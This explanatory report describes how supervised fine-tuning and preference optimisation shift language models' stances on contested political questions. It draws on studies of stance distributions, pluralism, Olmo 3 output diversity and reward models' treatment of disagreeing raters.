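# How preference fine-tuning changes the stances language models take on contested questions

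## What a stance distribution is and how models are fine-tuned

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers build one in two phases. In pre-training, the network learns to predict a very large body of existing writing, and the result is called a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. It also changes how the model handles contested questions, which are questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ, such as whether a country should admit fewer immigrants.

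The change is visible in a single pair of outputs. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the same unfinished sentences to the base and fine-tuned "Instruct" versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The base model continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege" and went on in the style of a campaign leaflet, citing a statistic about counties without a provider. The Instruct model called the matter "a complex and sensitive topic" and began a neutral summary of the arguments for and against. The base model leaned right on another prompt, continuing "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the Instruct model described the proposal neutrally. The two gave similar advice on an uncontested topic, how to cook a steak.

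These are single completions, though, and the base model might well take the opposite stance if it were run again on the abortion sentence. A proper comparison requires an account of what the training did and a way to count answers across many completions instead of quoting individual ones.

### The stages of training

A base model continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives the example prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then continues into executive orders, an internet gambling act and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, stops after a two-sentence answer. Given a political prompt, a base model likewise continues in whatever voice the prompt suggests. Tam's base model completed "The ACLU fights for" in the first person plural,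 as though the civil-liberties group were writing.

Developers fine-tune a model to select from what it has learned, and they have a good reason to. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model should be aware of a misconception that half the population holds, but should not assert it half the time. It is much less clear what to select when half the population holds a view that, unlike a misconception, is not an error.

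The first stage of post-training is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The classic recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the SFT dataset held about 13,000 prompts. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, SFT minimizes the average of −log π(y|x) over the examples, which makes the example answers more likely. This objective doesn't separate the format of an example from its opinions, so the model learns to reproduce both.

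The next step is to collect preference judgments. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time across all kinds of prompts, only a few of which touched on controversial subjects. Ouyang and colleagues say the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. In newer pipelines the judge is often another model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 of the preference pairs for OLMo 3, an open model, came from a pipeline that used GPT-4.1 as the judge.

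A reward model turns the pairs into scores. It is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, r(x, y). The usual way to fit it is the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the scores to the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

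Training adjusts r until these predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. A gap of zero between two scores predicts an even split among raters, a gap of 1 predicts that about 73% will pick the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 predicts about 95%. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, because the predictions depend only on the gaps. More important for contested questions, an answer has one score regardless of who reads it. If progressives like one answer and conservatives like another, the reward model can't record which group preferred which, and the disagreement only makes the gap between the two scores smaller.

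In the last stage of the InstructGPT recipe the model writes answers to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and it is reliable only on text resembling what it has already scored. The objective therefore contains a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

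$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here π_ref is the starting model, normally the one that SFT produced. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from the new model. It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model concentrates on answers that the old one rarely gave. The KL coefficient λ sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence, so a small λ means strong optimisation. Most papers write β for this coefficient, but *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses β for its inverse, so it is easy to misread the direction when comparing plots across papers. The objective's exact optimum is the starting model reweighted toward high-reward answers.

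The whole procedure, with a reward model and reinforcement learning, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, has the same objective but does not use a separate reward model or sample new answers during training. It expresses the reward of an answer as λ log(π/π_ref), plus a term that cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. It then trains the model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of each winner relative to its loser. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get the most weight.

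*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a substitute for PPO that needs less computation because it doesn't train a second large network to estimate an answer's expected reward. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt (64 in the original experiments) and credits each answer with its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

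Lambert uses "preference fine-tuning" for the family of methods that includes RLHF and DPO. The broader term is useful because Llama 3.1, the model in the abortion example, was trained without reinforcement learning. Meta used several rounds of SFT, DPO and rejection sampling (generating many answers and training the model to imitate those that a reward model scores highest). More recent recipes, such as those of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, use SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as whether code passes its tests. A question about abortion has no such test, so this final stage can change a model's stances only as a side effect.

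### The stance distribution

A stance is the position that an answer takes: support, neutral or oppose. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) studies when in post-training a model's stances change. It defines a stance relative to a topic, not to the wording of the question, so someone who answers "yes" to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" opposes immigration.

Let T be a topic, X_T a set of prompts about it, and θ the model's parameters. The stance distribution is then

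$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in X_T,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,p(s\mid x,y,T)\,\big]_{s\in\{\text{support},\,\text{neutral},\,\text{oppose}\}}$$

To estimate a model's stance distribution on a topic, one picks a random prompt on the topic, lets the model answer it, estimates the probabilities that the answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic, and averages these probabilities over many repetitions. The three averages add up to one. Bhatia and colleagues call them the model's "value" on the topic. "Stance distribution" is the more modest name, since the numbers describe the model's answers without establishing what in the model produces them.

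To estimate the three numbers, Bhatia and colleagues took 50 questions on each of 11 topics from a collection contributed by people in 75 countries. They drew five answers per question, or 250 per topic, at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the sampling is). GPT-4o then judged each answer, and they used the probabilities it assigned to the three labels, not just its top choice. For example, an answer rated two-thirds likely to be supportive adds two-thirds of a point to support. To check these labels, two of the researchers reviewed 100 cases by hand and found 92% agreement with GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o in about 93% of 25,000 cases.

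One weakness of the scheme is its middle category, "neutral." GPT-4o is instructed to use this label both for answers that neither support nor oppose the topic and for answers that avoid taking a stance. A flat refusal may therefore get the same label as a careful essay on both sides.

### Four things that papers call a distribution

The formula above averages over both prompts and sampled answers. Other researchers hold one of these fixed or measure something else, so "the distribution of a model's opinions" can refer to at least four different quantities.

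Probabilities over answer options are the quickest to obtain. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the probability that the model gives to each option's label as its next token. Dierking and colleagues do this with the options in both orders and average the results, because the order can affect the choice. The probabilities are easy to compare with opinion polls, which report the share of people who chose each option. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists two collections of survey questions, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, as widely used for such comparisons. But as Tam observes, a model that has to pick "agree" or "disagree" cannot reply that there are arguments on both sides.

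Measuring stances over repeated samples requires open-ended answers. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) sampled five answers to each of 434 questions on controversial subjects. They had GPT-4 label each answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other", then computed the entropy of the labels for each question. Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers with a given label. It is 0 bits when all five labels agree and 1.92 bits when the five answers are spread as evenly as possible over the four labels.

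To measure how stances vary over rewordings, the researcher keeps the issue fixed and changes the wording of the question. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), for example, contains a suitable bank of 2,000 short questions about contested issues in the United States, each with a left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral wording. A model that goes along with the slant of every question will show a wide spread of stances across such a bank, but may take the same stance every time it is asked any one of the questions.

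The last quantity is the number of views within a single answer. Lake and colleagues' "both" label measures this crudely. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for directly training models, even small ones, to present several defensible perspectives in a response.

These quantities can come apart completely. The figures below are invented, for three imaginary models and the question of whether cities should cap rents.

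| Model | Probability of "yes" / "no" as options | Ten answers to one wording | Answers to ten different wordings | Views named in each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% / 50% | 5 support, 5 oppose | an even split under every wording | 1 |
| B | 95% / 5% | 10 neutral | neutral under every wording | 4 |
| C | 95% / 5% | 10 support | always support under five wordings, always oppose under the other five | 1 |

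Model B is as narrow as possible across repeated samples but the broadest of the three models within a single answer. It also leans strongly in the multiple-choice format but not in its open answers. Model C appears to support rent caps firmly, but its stance can change when the question is rephrased. Averaged over the ten wordings, the stance distribution is the same for A and C, at 0.5 support, 0 neutral and 0.5 oppose, although A is undecided on every wording and C is undecided on none of them. A claim that fine-tuning narrows a model's opinions is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which column of the table it refers to.

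### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of breadth that a developer might aim for, and its terms have become standard.

A model has distributional pluralism with respect to a population if it gives each answer to a prompt as often as that population does. If 60% of a country favours a policy, 60% of the model's answers should too. Researchers need this to pilot a survey on simulated respondents. It is harder to justify as a goal for a general chatbot, since nobody has settled which population the chatbot should match. Sorensen and colleagues also note that matching a population would give a common but harmful opinion its full share of the answers.

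Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, political scientists' term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The window for a question is the set of all its reasonable answers, and a model has Overton pluralism if its output covers the whole set, which it can do by combining them in one response. Someone has to decide which answers belong in the window, and deciding badly produces false balance, where a fringe position gets as much space as a mainstream one. Sorensen and colleagues propose stating how much support each view has as one remedy.

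Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to answer a question from a requested perspective, such as a school of ethics or a political outlook, and to reflect that perspective faithfully. The prompts behind the table specify no perspective, so its columns measure only the default stance, the one a model takes when nobody asks for a particular view. Dierking and colleagues insist on separating the two, because a model may favour one side by default and still argue the other side well when told to. It is difficult to decide which perspectives to allow, and to avoid caricature when the requested perspective is that of a group as broad as "conservatives".

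A model generally cannot meet all these targets with the same answer. Model B gives four views every time, so it may well have Overton pluralism on rent caps, but it does not match any population whose members mostly hold a single view. Model A matches an evenly divided city, but every answer it gives fails the Overton test. Whether a model matches a population also depends on whom one counts. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, keeps the three kinds of pluralism and adds the question of whether the judgments of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup should define success. If nearly all the city's tenants want the cap and nearly all its landlords reject it, model A represents the city accurately but does not accurately represent either group.

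## Which stage of training moves the stances

Comparing a base model with its finished version shows the combined effect of every stage of post-training, and that effect differs a good deal between model families. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 242 questions from the World Values Survey to 106 models and converted the answers into scores on ten broad values such as tradition, security and achievement. In Bloom 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the fine-tuned version's scores clustered more tightly than the base model's, around a different centre. Instruction tuning moved Qwen models' scores almost directly toward those of human respondents, but it moved earlier Llama models' scores at a considerable angle to that direction.

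Post-training therefore doesn't move all models toward the same stances, and the differences must come from what particular developers did. Finding the cause requires measuring a model's stances at intermediate points in training.

### Demonstrations set the stance

Bhatia and colleagues did this with the base models of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion). They saved copies of each model throughout training and estimated each copy's stance distribution by the method described above. For each stage, they report drift magnitude and drift time. Drift magnitude is a stance's share of the answers at the end of the stage minus its share at the start. Drift time is the fraction of the stage's steps that pass before the share comes within the margin of error of its peak or low point.

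Each SFT run used one of two public datasets. WildChat supplied about 256,000 training examples from real conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca supplied about 47,000 instructions with answers, which another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generated from 175 human-written examples. SFT on WildChat raised the smaller Llama's share of neutral answers on immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of the rise came in the first 9% of the training. SFT on Alpaca hardly changed the same base model's neutral share (+0.01) but raised its share of supportive answers by 0.15. The other models followed the same pattern, with larger shifts from WildChat than from Alpaca.

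The difference matches the stances in the two datasets. Bhatia and colleagues retrieved the examples closest in meaning to their test questions and had GPT-4o label each example's stance. In WildChat, 72.3% were neutral, and in Alpaca, 67% were supportive. The compilers of both datasets wanted to train models to follow instructions, not to teach them political views, but the example answers also contained stances.

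Of 500 neutral WildChat examples that Bhatia and colleagues examined further, 62% were refusals and only 38% engaged with the question evenly, so a model trained on WildChat may be learning to decline more than to weigh both sides. Some of Alpaca's supportive profile may reflect the choice of topics rather than an unusually supportive source. The 11 topics include fair labour rights and action on climate change, and few texts of any kind argue against fair labour rights. The choice of topics does not explain the contrast with WildChat, however, since the topics were the same for both.

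### Ordinary preference pairs rarely contrast stances

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models further on 60,908 pairs from each of two common preference datasets. UltraFeedback contains answers from several models, scored for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. HH-RLHF contains comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO (simple preference optimization), a variant of DPO whose objective doesn't include the starting model. SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and trains the model until the preferred answer's score exceeds the rejected answer's by a fixed margin.

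They conclude that preference fine-tuning caused "minimal to no value drift". The table shows the changes they report in the shares of support / neutral / oppose after training on UltraFeedback.

| Algorithm | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05 / −0.05 / +0.01 | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.20 / −0.18 / −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.07 / −0.13 / +0.06 | +0.02 / −0.12 / +0.10 | +0.01 / −0.10 / +0.10 |
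| SimPO | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.18 / −0.17 / −0.01 | +0.27 / −0.24 / −0.03 |

Ordinary preference data moved stances less than the WildChat demonstrations did, but it consistently moved them away from neutrality. The neutral share fell in all nine cells, and SimPO's drop of 0.17 was nearly half the size of the 0.38 increase that WildChat had produced in the smaller Llama on immigration. "Minimal" is a fair word for PPO's effect on abortion, but not for two of the three results on climate change. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20, both more than the 0.15 change on immigration that counted as a clear effect of SFT with Alpaca.

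In both datasets, Bhatia and colleagues found very little difference in stance between the chosen and rejected answers in most relevant pairs, which differed mainly in length, tone or style. This would explain why the effect was not larger, and it fits the training objective. The optimum is the starting model reweighted toward high-reward answers, so if supportive answers to a question receive no more reward than opposing ones, the model keeps the odds between them that it learned in SFT.

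The explanation doesn't account for the loss of neutral answers, though. UltraFeedback's scores may favour helpfulness, and a refusal is seldom the more helpful of two answers. Since most of WildChat's neutral answers were refusals, training on such scores could remove them and leave more answers with a stance, even if hardly any pairs contrast a supporting answer with an opposing one. Alternatively, the minority of pairs with a large difference in stance may mostly favour the same side. Bhatia and colleagues tested neither possibility.

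### When the pairs do contrast stances

To find out whether the data or the algorithms were responsible, Bhatia and colleagues built a preference dataset in which stance was the main difference. They had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a given position and one opposing it. They labeled the supportive answer as preferred throughout one version of the dataset and the opposing answer as preferred throughout the other.

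The three algorithms gave different results. For the smaller Llama, trained first on WildChat and tested on immigration, DPO raised support by 0.53 when the preferred responses were supportive and raised opposition by 0.46 when they were opposed. In the same two settings, SimPO raised support by 0.15 but opposition by only 0.02, while PPO left support unchanged and raised opposition by 0.08. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small shifts to the KL penalty, and found larger shifts when they weakened it. They describe DPO as amplifying stances that SFT already favours and moving only partway toward the others.

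Their results for other topics and models complicate this account. On abortion, DPO raised support by 0.84 in one version and opposition by 0.90 in the other, so it could move an overwhelmingly neutral model almost completely to either stance. On the death penalty, it raised opposition by 0.81 but support by only 0.30. How far DPO can move a model seems to depend heavily on the topic.

PPO also shifted stances substantially in some runs. When training started from the Alpaca model and the preferred answers expressed opposition, PPO raised opposition by 0.37 on immigration and by 0.54 on economic and social policy, compared with 0.08 and 0.06 when it started from the WildChat model. The KL penalty alone can't explain this gap, because the published settings give the same coefficient for all PPO runs. The gap more likely arises because PPO learns only from answers the model itself writes. The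 WildChat model nearly always declines to take sides, so it rarely produces an opposing answer for the reward model to score highly, whereas the Alpaca model often takes sides. The exact Alpaca figures may be wrong, because the appendix prints identical drift magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the figures can be right for at most one of the two models.

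The algorithms are also hard to rank because the DPO runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, twenty times that of the PPO and SimPO runs. The learning rate controls the size of each update to the model, so some of DPO's apparent effect on stances may come from this setting rather than from its objective. The synthetic test shows that preference fine-tuning can change stances a great deal when the responses in each preference pair take contrasting stances, but it is much weaker evidence about which algorithm changes them most.

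Later training can undo a lean that SFT has created. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used SFT to make 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B whose answers to multiple-choice survey questions ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then trained every copy further on various mixes of the two parties' answers. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mix brought each copy to an even split, however partisan it had been. With DPO, balanced data changed the copies little, and an extreme copy became even-handed only when a clear majority of the new data favoured the opposing party.

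SFT trains the model to reproduce the proportions in its data, whatever the model did before. In balanced DPO data, each party's answers are preferred as often as they are rejected, so training favors neither side overall and the model keeps its earlier lean. A developer who trains a slanted model on balanced preference pairs should therefore not expect them to correct the slant.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

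Another way to locate the change is to measure how varied a model's answers are at each stage, whichever side they take. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) does this for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers released the model at every stage of three separate training lines.

The Think line trains the base model to reason at length before answering. Its SFT data consist of about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning follow. The Instruct line has the same three stages but trains the model to answer directly, and its SFT data come from a broader set of sources. The RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO.

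Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, ranging from summaries and code to value questions. Their main measure converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and averages the distances between the vectors, so a score of 0 means that all the answers mean the same thing. Averaged over the tasks, the Think line lost 62% of the base model's diversity at SFT and a further 4 percentage points at DPO, then regained 4 at the reinforcement-learning stage. The Instruct line lost 38, 23 and 5 points at the same three stages. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity.

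The 38-point loss in the Instruct line is the combined effect of more than one training step, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model, which had already been through SFT. This second round restored much of the lost variety, probably because its data came from more sources. A second round of demonstrations can therefore widen or narrow a model's answers, depending on who wrote the demonstrations.

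One of the tasks used PRISM, the collection from which Bhatia and colleagues drew their questions. The table shows the semantic measure on PRISM next to a contradiction measure, for which a separate model checks whether pairs of answers imply or contradict each other. A contradiction score of 0 means the answers imply each other, 1 means they are neutral on balance, and anything above 1 means contradictions outweigh agreement.

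| Olmo 3 on PRISM | Think: semantic | Think: contradiction | Instruct: semantic | Instruct: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.408 | 1.09 | 0.408 | 1.09 |
| After SFT | 0.100 | 1.04 | 0.141 | 0.93 |
| After DPO | 0.089 | 1.07 | 0.096 | 0.97 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.091 | 1.04 | 0.090 | 0.95 |

The semantic measure of variety on PRISM falls by 78% in both lines. SFT accounts for about 97% of the loss in the Think line and 84% in the Instruct line. The RL-Zero models score between 0.367 and 0.400, close to the base model. Turning off the Think models' written reasoning did not restore the variety, so the loss comes from what the models learned, not from the format of their answers.

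The table doesn't establish a loss of viewpoints, because the semantic measure can't separate differences in stance from other differences in meaning. Sixteen answers that all oppose the death penalty, one through a story about a wrongful conviction and another through a table of costs, may score as far apart, while two answers built on the same template may score as close even if they take opposite sides. With DPO in the Instruct line, semantic variety drops by about a third even though contradiction rises slightly. In the Think line, the answers still contradict one another on balance after every stage, but Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot determine whether this reflects a real plurality of stances or incoherence. PRISM also contains many factual questions, which Bhatia and colleagues had to filter out before using it, and greater agreement on facts is not a loss of pluralism. Researchers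 also dispute how much of the general decline in diversity is harmful.

The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning need not make answers uniform, but reinforcement learning on human preferences might still do so. The main rewards for the RL-Zero models were for things like correct mathematics, working code and following formatting instructions, which don't depend on anyone's political or moral preferences. These models were also much weaker assistants, with 50–61% correct on a set of school mathematics problems, against 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

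Other work on the same Olmo 3 models gives the later stages a larger role. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly, and counted how often one answer made up more than 65% of 30 samples. This happened on 17.8% of 4,442 prompts for the base model, 35.8% after SFT, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning, so SFT contributed only a little over half of the total increase. But most of what the later stages added was fragile, and disappeared when the researchers put the same request into an everyday scenario, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. The study also measured arbitrary choices rather than stances on issues such as abortion. Its figures are still a reason to doubt that SFT does all the narrowing in every kind of answer.

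### How much belongs to preference judgments

The experiments so far used small open models. *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, a 2026 Google DeepMind research update by Engels and colleagues, compares commercial ones. The team gave the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the SFT stage, then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through the remaining stages. The two sets of models behaved very similarly on all the tests, which covered moral dilemmas for an AI system, unsafe answers, refusals of harmless requests, cheating on a programming task, and a sample of 50,000 user prompts.

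None of this measures stances on contested questions. The closest test, refusal of harmless requests, uses prompts that look dangerous rather than ones that divide the public. Engels and colleagues warn against extending the result to other model families or to future Gemini versions. Readers of the post objected that the experiments didn't include the pre-trained models before SFT, so the comparison can't separate the effect of SFT from that of pre-training. They also suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may have been weak, in which case a developer that put more effort into it might see a larger effect.

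The missing baseline matters for stances too, because a base model can already have political leanings. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025) classified samples of Olmo 3's training documents by political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1 in the main pre-training data, 6.28 to 1 in the SFT data and 4.46 to 1 in the DPO data. Across eight policy issues and three model families, including Olmo 3, the stances in the data correlated strongly with those in the models' answers (r = 0.88). The correlation was already present in most of the base models and persisted through post-training. It rests on only eight issues and doesn't prove causation, but it suggests that post-training often preserves an existing lean instead of creating one. The DPO ratio alone doesn't show that DPO moves a model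 left, because DPO learns from the difference between two answers, and both answers in a pair may lean left.

In direct comparisons of the two methods, SFT usually has the larger effect. Zhang and colleagues measured how far SFT and DPO each shifted two already fine-tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, on their ten values. SFT produced the larger shift in 19 of the 20 cases. Together with the results from Bhatia and colleagues and the PRISM figures for Olmo 3, this makes a reasonably strong case that demonstrations cause most of the immediate change. Preference pairs of the usual kind cause a smaller change, though it can reach a quarter of a model's answers on some topics.

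Preference judgments can influence a model's stances even when the change occurs during SFT, because demonstrations often carry the results of earlier preference training. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. When a small Llama learns from those answers to decline questions about immigration, SFT changes the Llama, but the habit may well have begun with the judgments of OpenAI's raters. Meta did something similar within a single pipeline for Llama 3.1, using a reward model to select the answers that the model then learned to imitate.

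A follow-up by the same Google DeepMind team shows how easily this inheritance happens. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and varied only which model wrote the answers. Flash picked up Gemini 3.1 Pro's habit of doubting that the year was 2026 when trained on that model's answers, but not when trained on Olmo's original ones. Deleting the prompts where an answer mentioned a date, about 7% of the total, had almost no effect on the habit, but replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed it. The team infers that a trait is hard to filter out of demonstrations but comparatively easy to pass on once a teacher model has acquired it, for instance through reinforcement learning.

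No one has yet run the corresponding experiment for contested questions, varying the teacher's preference training and then measuring the student's stances. The share of a model's neutrality that ultimately comes from preference judgments is therefore unknown, but it is probably much larger than the modest shifts during the preference stage suggest.

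## What raters and reward models favour when people disagree

Raters favour different answers to a contested question. A reward model gives each answer a single score, which depends on how training combines the raters' conflicting choices.

### One score for raters who disagree

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the scores of answers a and b equals the log-odds that a rater picks a over b. The model suits raters who share one standard and apply it with some noise. But the reward model learns the same gap whether each rater picks a 60% of the time or 60% of raters always pick a and the other 40% always pick b, because both produce a 60/40 split in the data.

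Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023, *Distributional Preference Learning*) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's politics or the instructions the rater was following. They prove that when there is hidden context, the reward model's fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to a rival, averaged over all its rivals, with an indifferent rater counting as half a vote for each side.

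A reward model fits the raters' choices best when each answer's predicted wins, added up over its rivals, match its actual wins. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the answer with the most actual wins gets the highest score. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score, and raters who compare every pair of answers equally often.

### When the balanced answer wins

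In a hypothetical example, raters compare three answers to whether cities should cap rents: one in favour (pro), one against (con) and one that sets out both sides (balanced). Of these raters, 40% rank the answers pro, balanced, con, and another 40% rank them con, balanced, pro. The remaining 20% put the balanced answer first and have no preference between the other two.

The balanced answer beats pro in 60% of comparisons because con supporters and the 20% of raters in the middle prefer it. It beats con by the same margin, and pro and con tie. Setting its reward ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 above that of each rival reproduces all three results exactly. The partisans' judgments therefore help train the reward model to prefer balance, even though only one rater in five ranks the balanced answer first and it would come last if raters voted for their favourite.

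That outcome depends on the 20% in the middle. If instead 55% of raters rank the answers pro, balanced, con and 45% rank them in reverse, the pro answer wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the other two. It then gets the highest score, although its lead over the balanced answer is only 0.13.

The result also depends on which answers are compared. If the 55/45 case also includes a refusal, and every rater ranks it below the balanced answer but above the answer for the side they oppose, the balanced answer now scores highest, even though no rater has changed their ranking of the original three. This is because the balanced answer always beats the refusal, while the pro answer beats the refusal only 55% of the time. The table gives each answer's Borda count, with its reward relative to the balanced answer in brackets.

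| Raters and answers | Pro | Balanced | Con | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40/40/20, three answers | 0.45 (−0.41) | 0.60 (0) | 0.45 (−0.41) | – |
| 55/45, three answers | 0.55 (+0.13) | 0.50 (0) | 0.45 (−0.13) | – |
| 55/45, refusal added | 0.55 (−0.37) | 0.67 (0) | 0.45 (−0.69) | 0.33 (−1.06) |

In the last row, the reward model predicts that 59% of raters would pick the balanced answer over the pro answer, but only 45% would. A developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that most raters want balance. The KL coefficient and the size of the balanced answer's lead in score both affect how often the trained model gives that answer.

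Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also rewards some dishonesty. If the pro supporters in the last row falsely ranked the refusal above the balanced answer, the balanced answer's count would fall from 0.67 to 0.48 and pro would rank first again. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but users with strong political views might, if their feedback is used in training.

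Comparisons also don't record how strongly a rater prefers an answer. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns to leave out a grant for low-income students because most of its users are better off and would rather read about something else. The harm to the few who need the grant is far larger than the inconvenience to the rest, but each choice counts equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover the ranking of answers by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They consider this only partly a defect, because a system that gave more weight to intense preferences could end up serving whoever holds the most extreme ones.

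Their remedy is to train a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tried it on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict without access to the raters' instructions. They then penalised answers with a wide range of scores, which made the reward model less likely to prefer harmful answers. On a contested question, the same penalty would probably favour the balanced answer even in the 55/45 case, because partisans disagree much more about the pro and con answers than about the balanced one.

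### Whose opinions reward models score highly

These results describe what a reward model would learn from a known group of raters. AI companies keep their preference data private, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table resembles a commercial model's raters. Researchers have instead examined open reward models.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven reward models score every answer option for 493 questions from OpinionQA, which draws on surveys of Americans. Elle converted the scores into shares that add up to one and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people in general. On PRISM, which Elle also tested, their similarity to all respondents combined ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. The ranking of groups by similarity was much more consistent across models, with an average rank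 correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. The best-matched groups were people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with more extreme political views and members of some religious groups ranked low.

This profile differs from what we would expect if reward models simply absorbed the views of liberal graduates. Converting scores to shares may explain part of the difference. A reward model that gives all the options similar scores produces a nearly even split, which will most closely match the answers of whichever group is most evenly divided. The same groups could then be the closest match for every model, even if no model favours their opinions.

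Elle also added prompts that told the reward model to answer as a member of a given group. Most of the models matched the group better without these prompts. Elle gathered most of the data in 2024, from open models small enough for a university to run, so the rankings may not hold for newer or commercial reward models.

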